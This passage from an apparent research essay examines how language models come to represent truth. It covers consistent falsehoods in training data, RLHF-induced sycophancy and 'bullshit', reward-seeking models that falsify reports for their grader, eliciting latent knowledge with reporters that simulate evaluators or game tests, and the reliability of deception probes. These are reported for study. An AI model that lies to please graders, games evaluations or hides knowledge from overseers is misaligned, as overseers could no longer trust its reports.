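The pairwise jump was the main evidence in the first version of the paper. Krestnikov now withdraws the claim that models filter a false system more strongly when its description is longer. In a direct test, the largest model's share did not rise as the number of constants that a false rule had to store went from 1 to 64. Krestnikov also withdraws the claims that consistent errors beat the truth and that the preference for truth appears at every model size. Compression may still explain the difference between random and consistent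 errors, but these experiments don't establish that it does.

### Errors that a model can learn to predict

Another experiment varied how predictable the errors were. In one corpus, each wrong answer was a random choice from about 17 possibilities. In another, it was the correct product plus one of ten offsets, chosen by the last digit of a number in the problem. Krestnikov trained models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters and scored those from both corpora against the same set of possible wrong answers. The correct answer's share was 54.5–56.8% with random errors and 43.1–44.7% with learnable errors. With a single consistent rule, it was again about 50%.

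These results don't show that the models had adopted the false system. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer got about 43% of the probability, the wrong answer that the rule prescribed got roughly a quarter, and other wrong answers got about a third. A model that had fully learned both systems would have split its probability evenly between the correct answer and the prescribed wrong one, so at least some of this model's errors seem to come from incomplete learning. The corpora also contained different problems, so one set may have been harder to learn.

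Models did filter one consistent rule, which added a fixed number to the first multiplication and left the rest of the solution correct. The correct answer's share was 55.6% in the largest of the four original models and 62.6% in the smallest. Krestnikov has no tested explanation. The rule may be harder to learn because it adds a step after the true multiplication, whereas a(b + c) = ab + c leaves a step out. If so, rules with more offsets to store should have been filtered more strongly, but they were not.

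How often a consistent error appears matters a great deal. Models preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs when 60% of solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. Random errors mislead models much less. With four random errors for every correct solution, the correct answer still had a 36.1% share, compared with the 20% expected from its frequency alone.

Realists can reply that real falsehoods rarely stay consistent with everything else. For example, the false rule a(b + c) = ab + c gives 10 for 2 × (3 + 4), but adding first gives 14. A corpus with many such checks would make the false rule hard to maintain. Krestnikov found that adding chained verification steps raised the pairwise score for a consistent rule, but has not measured the share in that case.

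The experiment on ordinary text doesn't settle this either. It replaced names throughout a set of Wikipedia paragraphs, turning every "France" into "Japan" and every "Paris" into "Tokyo", and models did not favour the original paragraphs. A consistent swap is close to the harmless relabelling that identifiability proofs allow. It keeps most relations between places intact, so a structural realist wouldn't expect a model to favour the originals.

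### Why a predictor might represent truth at all

A model could give correct answers without representing the difference between true and false statements in general. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) suggests that training to predict text can produce such a representation because true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If a page says the moon landing was a hoax, its next claim is more likely than usual to be that the earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can predict the second one better.

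In a set of 2,913 news articles, about 2.1% of events were labeled "certainly false", and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. This is limited evidence that falsehoods cluster in the same texts, because labels of this type record whether an event happened according to the article. If an article accurately reported that a minister did not resign, the resignation would be labeled false.

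The researchers then built an artificial version of the pattern. Each training sequence contains two subjects and two attributes, such as "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. If there are many possible attributes, a model that works out from the first pair which kind of sequence it is reading can lower its loss on the last attribute by

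−ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

This is 0.69 if half the sequences are true and 0.056 if 99% are.

After reading "France, Paris", the network adds the attribute it has memorised for France and subtracts the one it has just read. If the two match, they largely cancel, which leaves a list of smaller numbers. The next step rescales every such list to the same overall size, and this magnifies whatever is left, including the network's prediction for Japan. The network therefore predicts "Tokyo" more confidently after a true statement than after a false one. The same rescaling lets a linear probe separate true sequences from false ones.

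A one-layer network trained on data in which 99% of sequences were true learned in two stages. It memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches, and then predicted them confidently even after a false statement. A linear encoding of truth appeared quite abruptly after about 7,500 batches, and at about the same time the network became less confident after false statements. The encoding did not appear when every training sequence was true, so in this network it depended on having some falsehoods in the data.

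Ravfogel and colleagues found the same two stages when they trained small transformers on simple English sentences. In Llama-3-8B, an ordinary pretrained language model, a statement's correct ending was about 4.5 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. Shifting the model's internal activity from the "false" average towards the "true" average tended to make the correct ending more likely. These results fit the theory, but the researchers acknowledge that a large model may well compute truth in some other way.

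"True" here only means consistent with most of the training data. If most sequences had paired Japan with Kyoto, the network would have encoded "Japan, Kyoto" as true and "Japan, Tokyo" as false. A model trained on the weather station's log might learn to recognise the days when a careless clerk was on duty, because a day with one mistake is more likely to contain others. It would not learn in this way that the thermometer reads high, because no entry in the log contradicts that error.

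### Models trained only on old text

Historical text offers a natural test, since it contains many claims that most writers accepted and that we now know to be false. Several groups have trained models on such text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. It was the largest such model at its release. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens.

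Both groups measured the models' loss per byte on descriptions of later events, where a higher loss means the text was harder to predict. For talkie, the loss rose for events after 1930, most steeply for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise after the cutoff in several historical models, but not in a modern Llama model. The cutoffs are imperfect, however. talkie can name the American president of 1936 and has learned about the post-war division of Germany, because some later text got past the filters.

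*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out that prompting a modern model to play a Victorian doesn't reliably remove its later knowledge. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) probed Llama 3.3 70B while it played historical figures. A truth probe gave average scores of +0.41 to statements that were true and accepted at the time, −1.10 to false statements that the figure would have believed, and −0.97 to false statements that the figure would have rejected. A separate probe identified with 95.2% accuracy which false statements the figure would endorse, and its direction was almost unrelated to that of the truth probe. So the modern model seems to represent both what is true by modern standards and what a Victorian would say.

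The same three kinds of statement would make a good test of a historical model. If a probe trained on uncontroversial facts also classified "light travels through the ether" as true in a model of nineteenth-century text, that would suggest the probe tracks the consensus in the historical record. Krestnikov's results and those of Ravfogel and colleagues both suggest the probe would do this, because the ether was part of a consistent system and most physicists accepted it. A realist might hope for signs of doubt, since old astronomy books also report the drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory couldn't fully explain. The talkie and TypewriterLM tests mostly concern later events and general ability, so they don't settle this.

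Some evidence suggests that these models learn about the people who wrote their training text as well as about the world. The blog post *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, from Res Obscura, describes asking talkie 70 times about its profession, age and home. The answers overwhelmingly described men, often in London, with professions such as physician and journalist, much like those writers. But talkie did about as well on basic numeracy as a "modern twin" with the same architecture trained on web pages, because arithmetic hasn't changed since 1930 and appears in both training sets.

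Levine and colleagues repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model with a 1911 cutoff could discover general relativity. The GPT-1900 project tried an easier task. Its developer trained a model on pre-1900 text and then, according to the model page *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, used reinforcement learning to train it to explain why nineteenth-century physics fails to account for observations such as the photoelectric effect. Success at this task is weak evidence for realism, because someone who knew modern physics chose the observations and told the model that they were a problem.

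### Approval can change statements more than beliefs

Falsehoods can also enter through rewards. A common method of preference alignment is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the standard mathematical treatment, the best policy after this training satisfies

new odds of answer A over B = old odds × exp[(reward of A − reward of B) / β]

where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. This formula changes only how likely each answer is. A model could therefore keep an accurate estimate of the facts and still give a different answer.

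In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with simulated shopping assistants based on small Llama models. A user asks for a product with some feature, and the assistant's private information shows that the cheapest product has the feature, shows that it lacks it, or leaves the matter open. The users could see only the price, and RLHF trained the assistant for their immediate satisfaction. This is how often one of the models, Llama-3-8B, then claimed that the product had the feature:

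| What the assistant's information showed | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

RLHF multiplied the odds of a positive claim by about 6 when the claim was true, 21 when the assistant couldn't know, and 16 when it was false. Most of the change was therefore a general shift towards making positive claims. The claims still depended on the facts, but much less than before.

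To estimate what the model believed, Liang and colleagues asked a separate multiple-choice question and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. They then calculated

Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

which is 0 if claims follow beliefs perfectly and 1 if they are unrelated. (A consistent liar would also score 0, because a perfect negative correlation still shows attention to the truth.) The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF. The researchers conclude that the model had become "uncommitted" to reporting the truth, more than confused about it.

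This is good evidence that rewarding approval can make what a model says differ from what it can report in another format. But the multiple-choice answer is also an output, so it measures belief only indirectly. The relevant facts were in the prompt, so the experiment tested whether the model could still read a product description, not whether its long-term knowledge survived. The reward was also unusually bad, since nobody checked whether the product worked before rating the conversation.

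### Deference that comes from pretraining

Not all agreement with users comes from approval training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from pretrained base models to finished chatbots. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a suggestion such as "I think the answer is B", and measured

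lead = log P(model's own answer) − log P(suggested answer)

push = lead without the suggestion − lead with it

A confident model can be influenced without changing its answer, so influence has to be distinguished from a change of answer. If a model assigns 90% to its own answer and 10% to the suggested one, its own answer leads by 2.2 in natural log-odds, and a suggestion that shifts the log-odds by 1.5 leaves the answer unchanged. If the model starts at 75% and 25%, the lead is 1.1, and the same shift changes its answer.

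Every base model already shifted its answers toward suggestions in the prompt, and shifted them more when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable source. We should expect this from training on text, because writers who quote a professor's answer often go on to agree with it. Post-training mostly made the models more confident and changed the size of these effects.

Models' tendency to give way in conversation had a different origin. When the user objected with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models largely kept their answers, but every post-trained version gave way more often than its base model. When the objection named another answer, most post-trained models abandoned firmly held answers about as readily as loosely held ones. A model that treated the objection as evidence should have changed its answer less often when it was more confident, so Yao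 and colleagues interpret this as compliance instead of a change of mind.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes two ways approval training could cause sycophancy. The reward itself may overvalue agreement, or optimising harder against a fixed reward may increase agreement more than truthfulness. The paper proposes considering only policies that are no more sycophantic than the base model and choosing the one closest to the usual RLHF result.

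### Changes inside the model

Approval training also changes a model's internal activity, so its beliefs don't stay entirely fixed while its statements change. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on ordinary true and false statements and tested whether they could detect sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to match the user's. A probe's score was its chance of ranking a random honest answer above a random lie, so guessing would score 0.5. The score was 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, and fell to 0.62 and 0.59 respectively in the chat versions.

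A probe trained directly on sycophantic lies could still detect them almost perfectly in the 70B chat model. Post-training seems to have moved the internal signs of these lies further from those of other falsehoods, without removing them.

These results favor the view that training changed what the models say rather than what they believe, but they don't guarantee that the beliefs would survive longer training. Suppose the weather model estimates 18 degrees, and a grader rewards it for saying 22 on warm afternoons. If the estimate no longer affects any rewarded answer, the reward does nothing to preserve it, and later updates could overwrite it.

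Rewards can also teach a model truths about its grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested earlier and later versions of a model from OpenAI's o3 line by giving them different beliefs about what their grader wanted and measuring how often they lied. In one test, the model could succeed only by falsifying regulatory reports. Changing those beliefs had little effect on how often the early version lied but a large effect on the late one. At the weather station, a model like this might say 18 to a grader with a better thermometer, so a true answer wouldn't show that it was trying to be honest.

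## What each view implies for eliciting latent knowledge

If a model's internal estimate of the facts survives approval training, developers want the model to report that estimate, even when they can't check it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named this problem and introduced its standard example in *Eliciting latent knowledge*.

### The guarded diamond

An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery, and people watch the vault through a camera. The system's predictor is a network that takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video that would follow. People rate predicted videos, and the system looks for actions whose predicted video they would rate highly.

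Some of these action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief put a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The predicted video would look fine, but Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must in some sense "know" about the screen, because it got the video right.

Developers therefore add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal activity to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They can train the reporter only on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. They hope it will also answer correctly when people can't tell what happened.

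### Two reporters with the same score

To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human both reason with networks of linked variables, but not the same ones. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the human has a single variable for where the diamond is. Training could then produce either of two reporters:

- **The direct translator** works out the human's variables from the predictor's. It searches the points in space for the diamond and reports where it is.
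- **The human simulator** takes only the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

Suppose the developers have 1,000 training questions that people can answer with certainty. After training, the system processes 100 cases in which a thief has tampered with the camera and taken the diamond.

| | Right on 1,000 training questions | Right on 100 tampered cases |
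|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 1,000 | 100 |
| Human simulator | 1,000 | 0 |

If each reporter gives its answers a probability of 0.99, both have an average training loss of 0.01. More questions of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them, whether used for training or held out for testing.

Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse. Suppose people mislabelled 10 of the 1,000 training cases because they always overlook thefts in one dark corner. The simulator predicts these mistakes, so its loss stays at 0.01, but the translator's loss rises to 0.056 and training now favours the simulator.

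*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* argues that the problem with a simulator is the reporter's structure, not its motives. The simulator reasons from the video and ignores what the predictor has worked out. It has only learned to answer questions that people can answer, so it cannot answer harder ones, however honest it is. On this account, removing a model's sycophancy would not turn a simulator into a translator. This seems right when the labels are perfect, but when they contain predictable mistakes, training also rewards the reporter for copying the labeller.

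### Rewarding answers that vary with the world

If the training score can't separate the two reporters, developers could add a regulariser, an extra term that penalises some other feature of the reporter, such as its complexity. A complexity penalty would count against the simulator, which has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. It would also count against the translator, which becomes more complex as the predictor grows and its concepts become less like ours. Since the simulator stays the same size, the penalty could favour it if the predictor is large enough.

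In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and his co-authors worked, offered prizes for better ideas. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. One group of proposals would reward a reporter if its answers vary with what is happening in the world. If two situations produce identical videos but the diamond is safe in only one, the translator gives different answers and the simulator cannot.

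The counterexample is a reporter that varies its answers at random. Suppose 1,000 videos look identical, but 100 of them hide a theft. The translator outputs "stolen" for exactly those 100. A modified simulator could estimate that a person would put the chance of theft at one in ten, then use an irrelevant detail of the predictor's state as a source of randomness. It would also output "stolen" for about 100 videos, but only about 10 of them would hide a theft. Its answers vary as much as the translator's, so it gets the same reward.

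A natural fix is to reward answers that help a second AI, for instance to guess the predictor's internal activity, but a reporter could hide the useful information in its choice of words. If developers prevented this, it could hide the information in its answers to questions that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The Alignment Research Center gave prizes to proposals that survived the counterexamples it had already listed, even when it had found a new counterexample that defeated them.

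These counterexamples describe possible failures without showing that they are likely. Christiano and colleagues want a training strategy that works however the predictor reasons, so they reject a strategy if they can find one plausible case where it fails. A developer willing to accept a strategy that usually works might reasonably try several of the rejected ones.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

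*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* states the problem mathematically, using causal influence diagrams. Such a diagram has nodes for facts about the world, for an agent's decisions and for its reward, with arrows to show what influences what. An arrow from a fact to a decision means that the agent can see that fact when it decides. For a log model whose grader checks answers against the log, the diagram is

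air temperature → log entry → model's answer → reward

log entry → grader's judgment → reward

The air temperature is latent for the grader because no arrow runs directly from it to the grader's judgment. A second, accurate thermometer on the grader's desk would add that arrow.

The paper uses one diagram for the real environment and another for what the agent believes about it. If someone asks about a variable Y, the answer y is

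truthful if Y = y

honest if P(Y = y | what the agent sees) is at least as high as for any other value, according to the agent's own beliefs

An honest agent reports its best guess. If it assigns a probability of 0.4 to 18 degrees and 0.3 each to 17 and 19, its honest answer is "18", with no mention of doubt. An honest answer can still be false. A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time is honest but not truthful when he repeats one of their mistakes.

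Honest answers and true answers coincide when the agent's observations determine the value of Y and the agent is robust enough. By Richens and Everitt's theorem, the agent's causal model approaches the true one as the agent becomes more robust. Given the observations, the true model assigns the correct value a probability of 1, so a sufficiently robust agent's model assigns it more than one half. The agent's best guess is then correct, so reporting it honestly gives the true answer.

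The referee doesn't meet the first condition, because his linesmen are sometimes wrong. A log model might meet it if the thermometer's error is constant and the clerk is careful, since a reading of 20 then always means a temperature of 18. Even when the condition fails, rewarding true answers encourages honesty, because an agent expects its best guess to be the answer most likely to earn the reward.

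But developers can only reward answers that their grader judges true. The next theorem concerns graders who make learnable mistakes, meaning that the judgment the agent should expect sometimes differs from the most probable truth. With such a grader, every robustly capable agent (one that earns as much reward as possible in every training condition) is an evaluation simulator.

Suppose the air is at 18 degrees and the model can work this out, but the log has it at 20. If the grader accepts 18 nine times out of ten and otherwise picks a figure at random, the model's best answer is still 18. If the grader always accepts only the figure in the log, the best answer is 20. Random mistakes by the grader therefore do much less harm than predictable ones, as with the random and consistent errors in Krestnikov's training data.

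This theorem is not very surprising, since an agent that agrees with its grader as often as possible will agree with the grader's predictable mistakes. Real models don't earn the maximum reward in every condition, so the theorem shows which way training pushes them but not how far.

The impossibility theorem applies to graders who make no mistakes during training but would make some in other conditions. During training, the goals "say what is true" and "say what the grader will judge true" lead to the same answers, as with the 1,000 training questions about the diamond. An agent with the second goal, the evaluation simulator, is as capable as one with the first, so a training strategy that doesn't favor some capable agents over others may produce it.

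"May" matters here because the theorem doesn't establish how probable this outcome is. A strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. The paper's abstract extends the conclusion to any feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour. This claim is stronger than the theorem, because the learner's inductive bias could reliably favour translators even if the feedback concerned only behaviour, and developers might come to know this.

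The theorem also doesn't rule out strategies that use internal evidence. For example, developers might reject any reporter that never reads the part of the predictor that tracks the diamond. This strategy would treat the two reporters differently, but developers would need a reliable way to find that part. As future work, the paper proposes using feedback from interpretability methods, which study a network's internal workings.

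### Telling the model who is grading

Another way to break the tie is to tell the model how reliable each grader is, and then ask for the answers that a more reliable grader would approve. The Alignment Research Center considered this idea but objected that the model might learn how graders at each level of reliability produce their labels, and then behave badly when given a level that never occurred in training.

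*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of it on single-digit addition. A user proposed an answer to a sum, and a small language model had to say whether it was correct. When the user was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for saying "incorrect" and a reward of s for saying "correct", where s measured how easily the grader was swayed. During training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and the prompt described it. The researchers then tested the model with a prompt that described a grader who could not be swayed.

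The model accepted wrong answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% after training without the descriptions and 47.6% when the descriptions didn't match the rewards. The 21.6% is an average over nine training runs, of which six worked well and three failed.

This is only weak evidence that a model can go beyond its best grader. Whenever s was below 1, the honest answer earned more, so training included many graders who rewarded the truth. In the test, the model had to continue a pattern it had seen, on sums that people can check. But in the diamond case, the screen would fool every available grader.

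*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision (2026)* uses peer prediction, a method from economics that scores an answer by how well it helps predict other participants' answers. The paper reports that honest answers score higher than deceptive ones, including in tests where a very small model judged much larger ones. Using this method to elicit latent knowledge is difficult because models tend to share mistakes, and a mistake that every participant makes predicts the others' answers very well.

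Developers want a model that stays honest after training, when its answers are no longer rewarded. A method that rewards honest answers when they are given solves a different problem. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* points out that an auction can give bidders a reason to reveal what an object is worth to them because the winner actually gets the object.

### When the model has no such variable

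The theorems assume that the agent and the people questioning it divide the world into the same variables. Without this assumption, it isn't clear what an honest answer would be, because the question may be about something that has no counterpart in the agent's model. This situation is called ontology mismatch.

Christiano and colleagues describe an AI that models the world as atoms, while people think in terms of solid objects. Another AI might predict society using principles that don't refer to individual people or their beliefs. They worry most about messier mismatches, in which people would not recognise the AI's internal categories as concepts under any description. The realist, instrumentalist and structural views have different implications for these cases.

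If realists are right, a very good predictor represents the diamond in some form, so the reporter has something to translate. But even where Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about natural latents guarantees that a translation exists, the translation may be very complicated, which makes training more likely to produce a human simulator instead. Realism therefore implies that the model contains the answer, but not that training will find a reporter that gives it.

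A correct translation can also lose something important. Until the nineteenth century, people used "jade" for two different minerals without knowing it. If a predictor distinguished the two and predicted that one would replace the other in the vault, "the jade is still there" would correctly translate that prediction into the language of the time, but it would mislead an owner who turned out to need the original mineral.

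Instrumentalists can question whether the predictor knows anything about the diamond. The argument that it must know about the screen is persuasive, because the screen determines what the camera shows. But once the screen is up, the video will be the same whether or not the thief takes the diamond, so the predictor might represent the screen but have no estimate of where the diamond is.

Realists can reply that the diamond may matter later, for example if the screen slips. Rofin and colleagues showed that training can reward a network for computing something before it affects the output. But the reward may be tiny. Suppose the screen slips in one video in 100, and the thief takes the diamond half the time. Knowing whether he took it would lower the average loss by at most 0.01 × 0.69, or about 0.007 per video. Whether a network learns something that lowers the loss so little depends on how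 much data it has and what else it could learn instead.

This gives developers a reason to add sensors, one that Christiano and colleagues don't emphasise. They doubt that more sensors would solve the problem, because a sufficiently clever plan could fool them all. But a scale under the pedestal would also make representing the diamond useful for the predictor's predictions, at least in situations where the scale works. If instrumentalists are right, adding such sensors could help more than any improvement to the reporter.

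On the structural view, a reporter could translate the relations that the predictor and the questioner share. If the diamond and a glass copy had always looked the same on camera, the vault predictor might represent that an object had left the room but not distinguish the diamond from the copy. The reporter could then answer "Did anything leave?" but not "Is the real diamond still here?"

Developers who accept the instrumentalist or structural view should therefore let the reporter output "no estimate" when the predictor has none. A reporter limited to yes or no will answer even then, and the developers won't know which answers are based on the predictor's estimates.

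### Dictionaries that make the teacher right

Even a reporter that translates the predictor's state might match human words to the wrong parts of it. This objection comes from mathematical logic, where a consistent set of sentences can always be made true by choosing suitable things for its words to refer to. A large predictor contains many possible referents. Because the human teacher's answers are the only feedback, any matching that makes those answers true under it will fit the training feedback.

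For example, the reporter's dictionary might translate "the diamond is on the pedestal" as the internal state that makes the predictor show a diamond in the video. All 1,000 training answers would then be true, but all 100 answers about tampered cases would be wrong. This reporter reads the predictor's state accurately and doesn't simulate anyone, but it matches the sentence to the wrong part of that state. The problem is related to Newman's objection to structural realism.

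One reply is to require a simple dictionary. Suppose half of the 1,000 answers are "yes". An internal state that has nothing to do with the diamond would match all of them with probability about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. At most about 2²⁰⁰ dictionary entries can be described in 200 bits, so the chance that any unrelated one fits is no more than about 2⁻⁸⁰⁰. A limit on length therefore makes coincidental matches very unlikely. But it doesn't exclude the entry for what the camera will show, which is simple and matches the training answers for a reason other than chance.

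Another reply is to test whether the entry plays the right causal role. Developers could change the internal state that supposedly means "the diamond is on the pedestal", run the rest of the predictor's computation, and ask the reporter what happens next. If the state really stands for the diamond, changing it should also change what the reporter says a visitor would find behind the screen. The Alignment Research Center gives a counterexample to training with this test, in which the reporter detects that someone has altered the predictor and then gives whatever answers the test requires. A reporter is much less likely to learn to do this if developers use the test only to check finished reporters.

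Philosophers have asked more generally what makes an interpretation correct. *ELK Thought Dump* discusses the "radical interpreter", an imaginary being who knows every relevant fact except what the words of a language mean. This being could compare the predictor's states with the actual position of the diamond. Developers can do this only in cases they can check, where the two dictionaries agree. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers considers whether philosophical theories of what gives internal states their meaning could help keep a log of an AI system's beliefs and other attitudes.

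Such a theory might appeal to the predictor's training history. If an internal state first developed because it helped the predictor keep track of solid objects, that is a reason to interpret it as being about objects and not about images. Researchers could look for this evidence by studying the predictor at many points during training. Realists can treat it as evidence about which dictionary is correct. Instrumentalists may answer that if two dictionaries both account for everything the predictor does, no further fact makes one of them right.

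### Elicitation without labels for the hard cases

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tests whether existing methods can get true answers from language models without human labels for the hard questions. Unsupervised methods, such as contrast-consistent search, use no labels and look for answers that are logically consistent or predict one another. Easy-to-hard methods learn from labels on an easy task and then try to answer harder questions. The researchers applied both to Llama 3.1 models with no training after pretraining.

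In the first test, the models saw a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem, along with a distracting remark that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. The remark lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense usually by less than 2. In another test, the methods had to judge whether political statements were factually correct. Nearly all of them produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning more closely than their factual accuracy.

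These are mild versions of the dictionary problem, because the methods found a real feature of the statements but not the one the prompt was about. The researchers attribute this to the methods picking up whichever feature is most prominent inside the model.

The next test resembles the vault more closely, because dangerous cases were rare in the training data. The methods had to distinguish safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. Their scores use the same measure as those of Ying and colleagues' truth probes, so guessing would give 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe scored above 0.75. That probe, trained only on statements about which of two numbers is larger, scored 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter one.

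On the smaller model, contrast-consistent search could reach 0.75 when half of the training examples were malicious, so at least some of the failure came from the training examples rather than a lack of information in the model. The success on the larger model is encouraging for realists, since a probe trained on numbers would be unlikely to detect malicious commands unless the model represented something fairly general. But one good result on one task doesn't establish that what the model represented was truth.

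The last test bears on the instrumentalist's worry that a model may have nothing to report. The researchers mixed maths solutions with political value judgments, such as claims about what a government ought to do. A good method should give extreme scores to the maths solutions and intermediate ones to the value judgments. Some methods scored above 0.8 on the maths alone. But for every method without labels for the hard cases, the maths accounted for less than 60% of the variation in scores. A figure of 50% would mean the method was about as confident on the value judgments as on the maths.

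A value judgment differs from a missing variable, and Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture was unrealistic. They also did not test methods that retrain the model, and combining several of the methods they did test helped only partly. Still, a developer who used one of the tested methods to ask the predictor about the diamond could get a confident answer even if the predictor had no estimate, and would have no labels to check the answer against.

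## What honesty probes measure

Researchers build honesty probes to detect when a model produces a statement it represents as false, without trusting the model's answers. Most honesty probes start from a truth probe, which classifies statements as true or false from the model's internal activity. If the probe classifies a sentence the model has just produced as false, researchers infer that the model represents the sentence as false. That inference fails if the probe detects something that merely correlates with truth.

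### How to build a truth probe

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, introduced one of the simplest methods, called mass-mean probing:

1. Collect statements that are clearly true or false, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan", and label them.
2. Give each statement to the model and record the activity at one layer, usually at the last token.
3. Average the activity over the true statements, and subtract the average over the false ones. The result is a direction.
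4. Score a new statement by how far its activity lies along that direction, and count it as true if the score is above a threshold.
5. Test the probe on topics that were not in its training data.

In symbols, with h for a statement's activity,

direction = average h of true statements − average h of false statements

score = direction · h

In a layer with only two neurons, true statements might average (3, 1) and false ones (1, 2). Subtracting the false average from the true one gives the direction (2, −1). The point halfway between the averages scores 2.5, which can serve as the threshold. A new statement with activity (2.5, 1) scores 4, so the probe classifies it as true. Many researchers instead use logistic regression, which fits the direction and threshold to best predict the labels.

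Probes also need to be tested on negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes from earlier work that were right about common facts more than 80% of the time. Their accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% on data with negations, even after some training on other negated sentences. The problem may be smaller in newer models. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found that the directions for affirmative statements and for statements in general become more alike as models become more capable.

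A probe's threshold can also be set incorrectly. Researchers often report AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, which doesn't depend on a threshold. But anyone who uses a probe to flag lies has to choose one. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) rechecked a well-known deception probe that had reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of honest ones. It found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and after the correction the probe caught 73.2%. If 100 out of 100,000 answers were lies, the corrected probe would flag about 73 of them along with about 1,000 honest answers, so only about 7% of the flagged answers would be lies.

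### Searching for truth without labels

Human labels limit a truth probe's training data to questions that people can answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into a pair such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It subtracts the average activity of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and does the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. It then looks for a probe that minimises

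loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

averaged over all questions, where p(yes) and p(no) are the probabilities the probe gives to the two versions being true. The first term penalises inconsistency and the second penalises hedging. A probe that outputs 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. One that outputs 0.5 for everything is perfectly consistent but has a loss of 0.25.

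Across five models and ten datasets, the method was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. It also remained accurate when the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. In the one model this misled, the accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy stayed above 80%. Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would satisfy their consistency conditions.

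Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy the conditions that contrast-consistent search places on a probe. For example, a probe could give "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 when a question has an even number of letters, and do the reverse when the number is odd. This probe would have zero loss, although it has nothing to do with truth. The theorem doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could express it.

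Their experiments suggest that this is a practical problem too. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy at telling whether a review was positive fell to 50%, and many of them identified the added word perfectly. When the prompt included an opinion from a character called Alice, the probes learned her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. As in Canavan and colleagues' tests, the methods found the most prominent feature, which might be truth if nothing else stands out.

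### When experts and the truth agree

Using labels rules out Banana and Shed, but it can't distinguish truth from other features that match the labels. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that researchers have to test probes on settled facts, where "true" coincides with "accepted by the scientific community", "believed by most Westerners" and "easy to verify online".

Suppose experts are right about 95 of 100 test statements. The table compares a probe that detects expert consensus with two that detect truth, one of which makes random errors on 5% of statements.

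| Probe | Right on the 95 | Right on the other 5 | Score with true labels | Score with experts' labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, no errors | 95 | 5 | 100% | 95% |
| Truth, 5% random errors | about 90 | about 5 | 95% | about 90% |
| Consensus | 95 | 0 | 95% | 100% |

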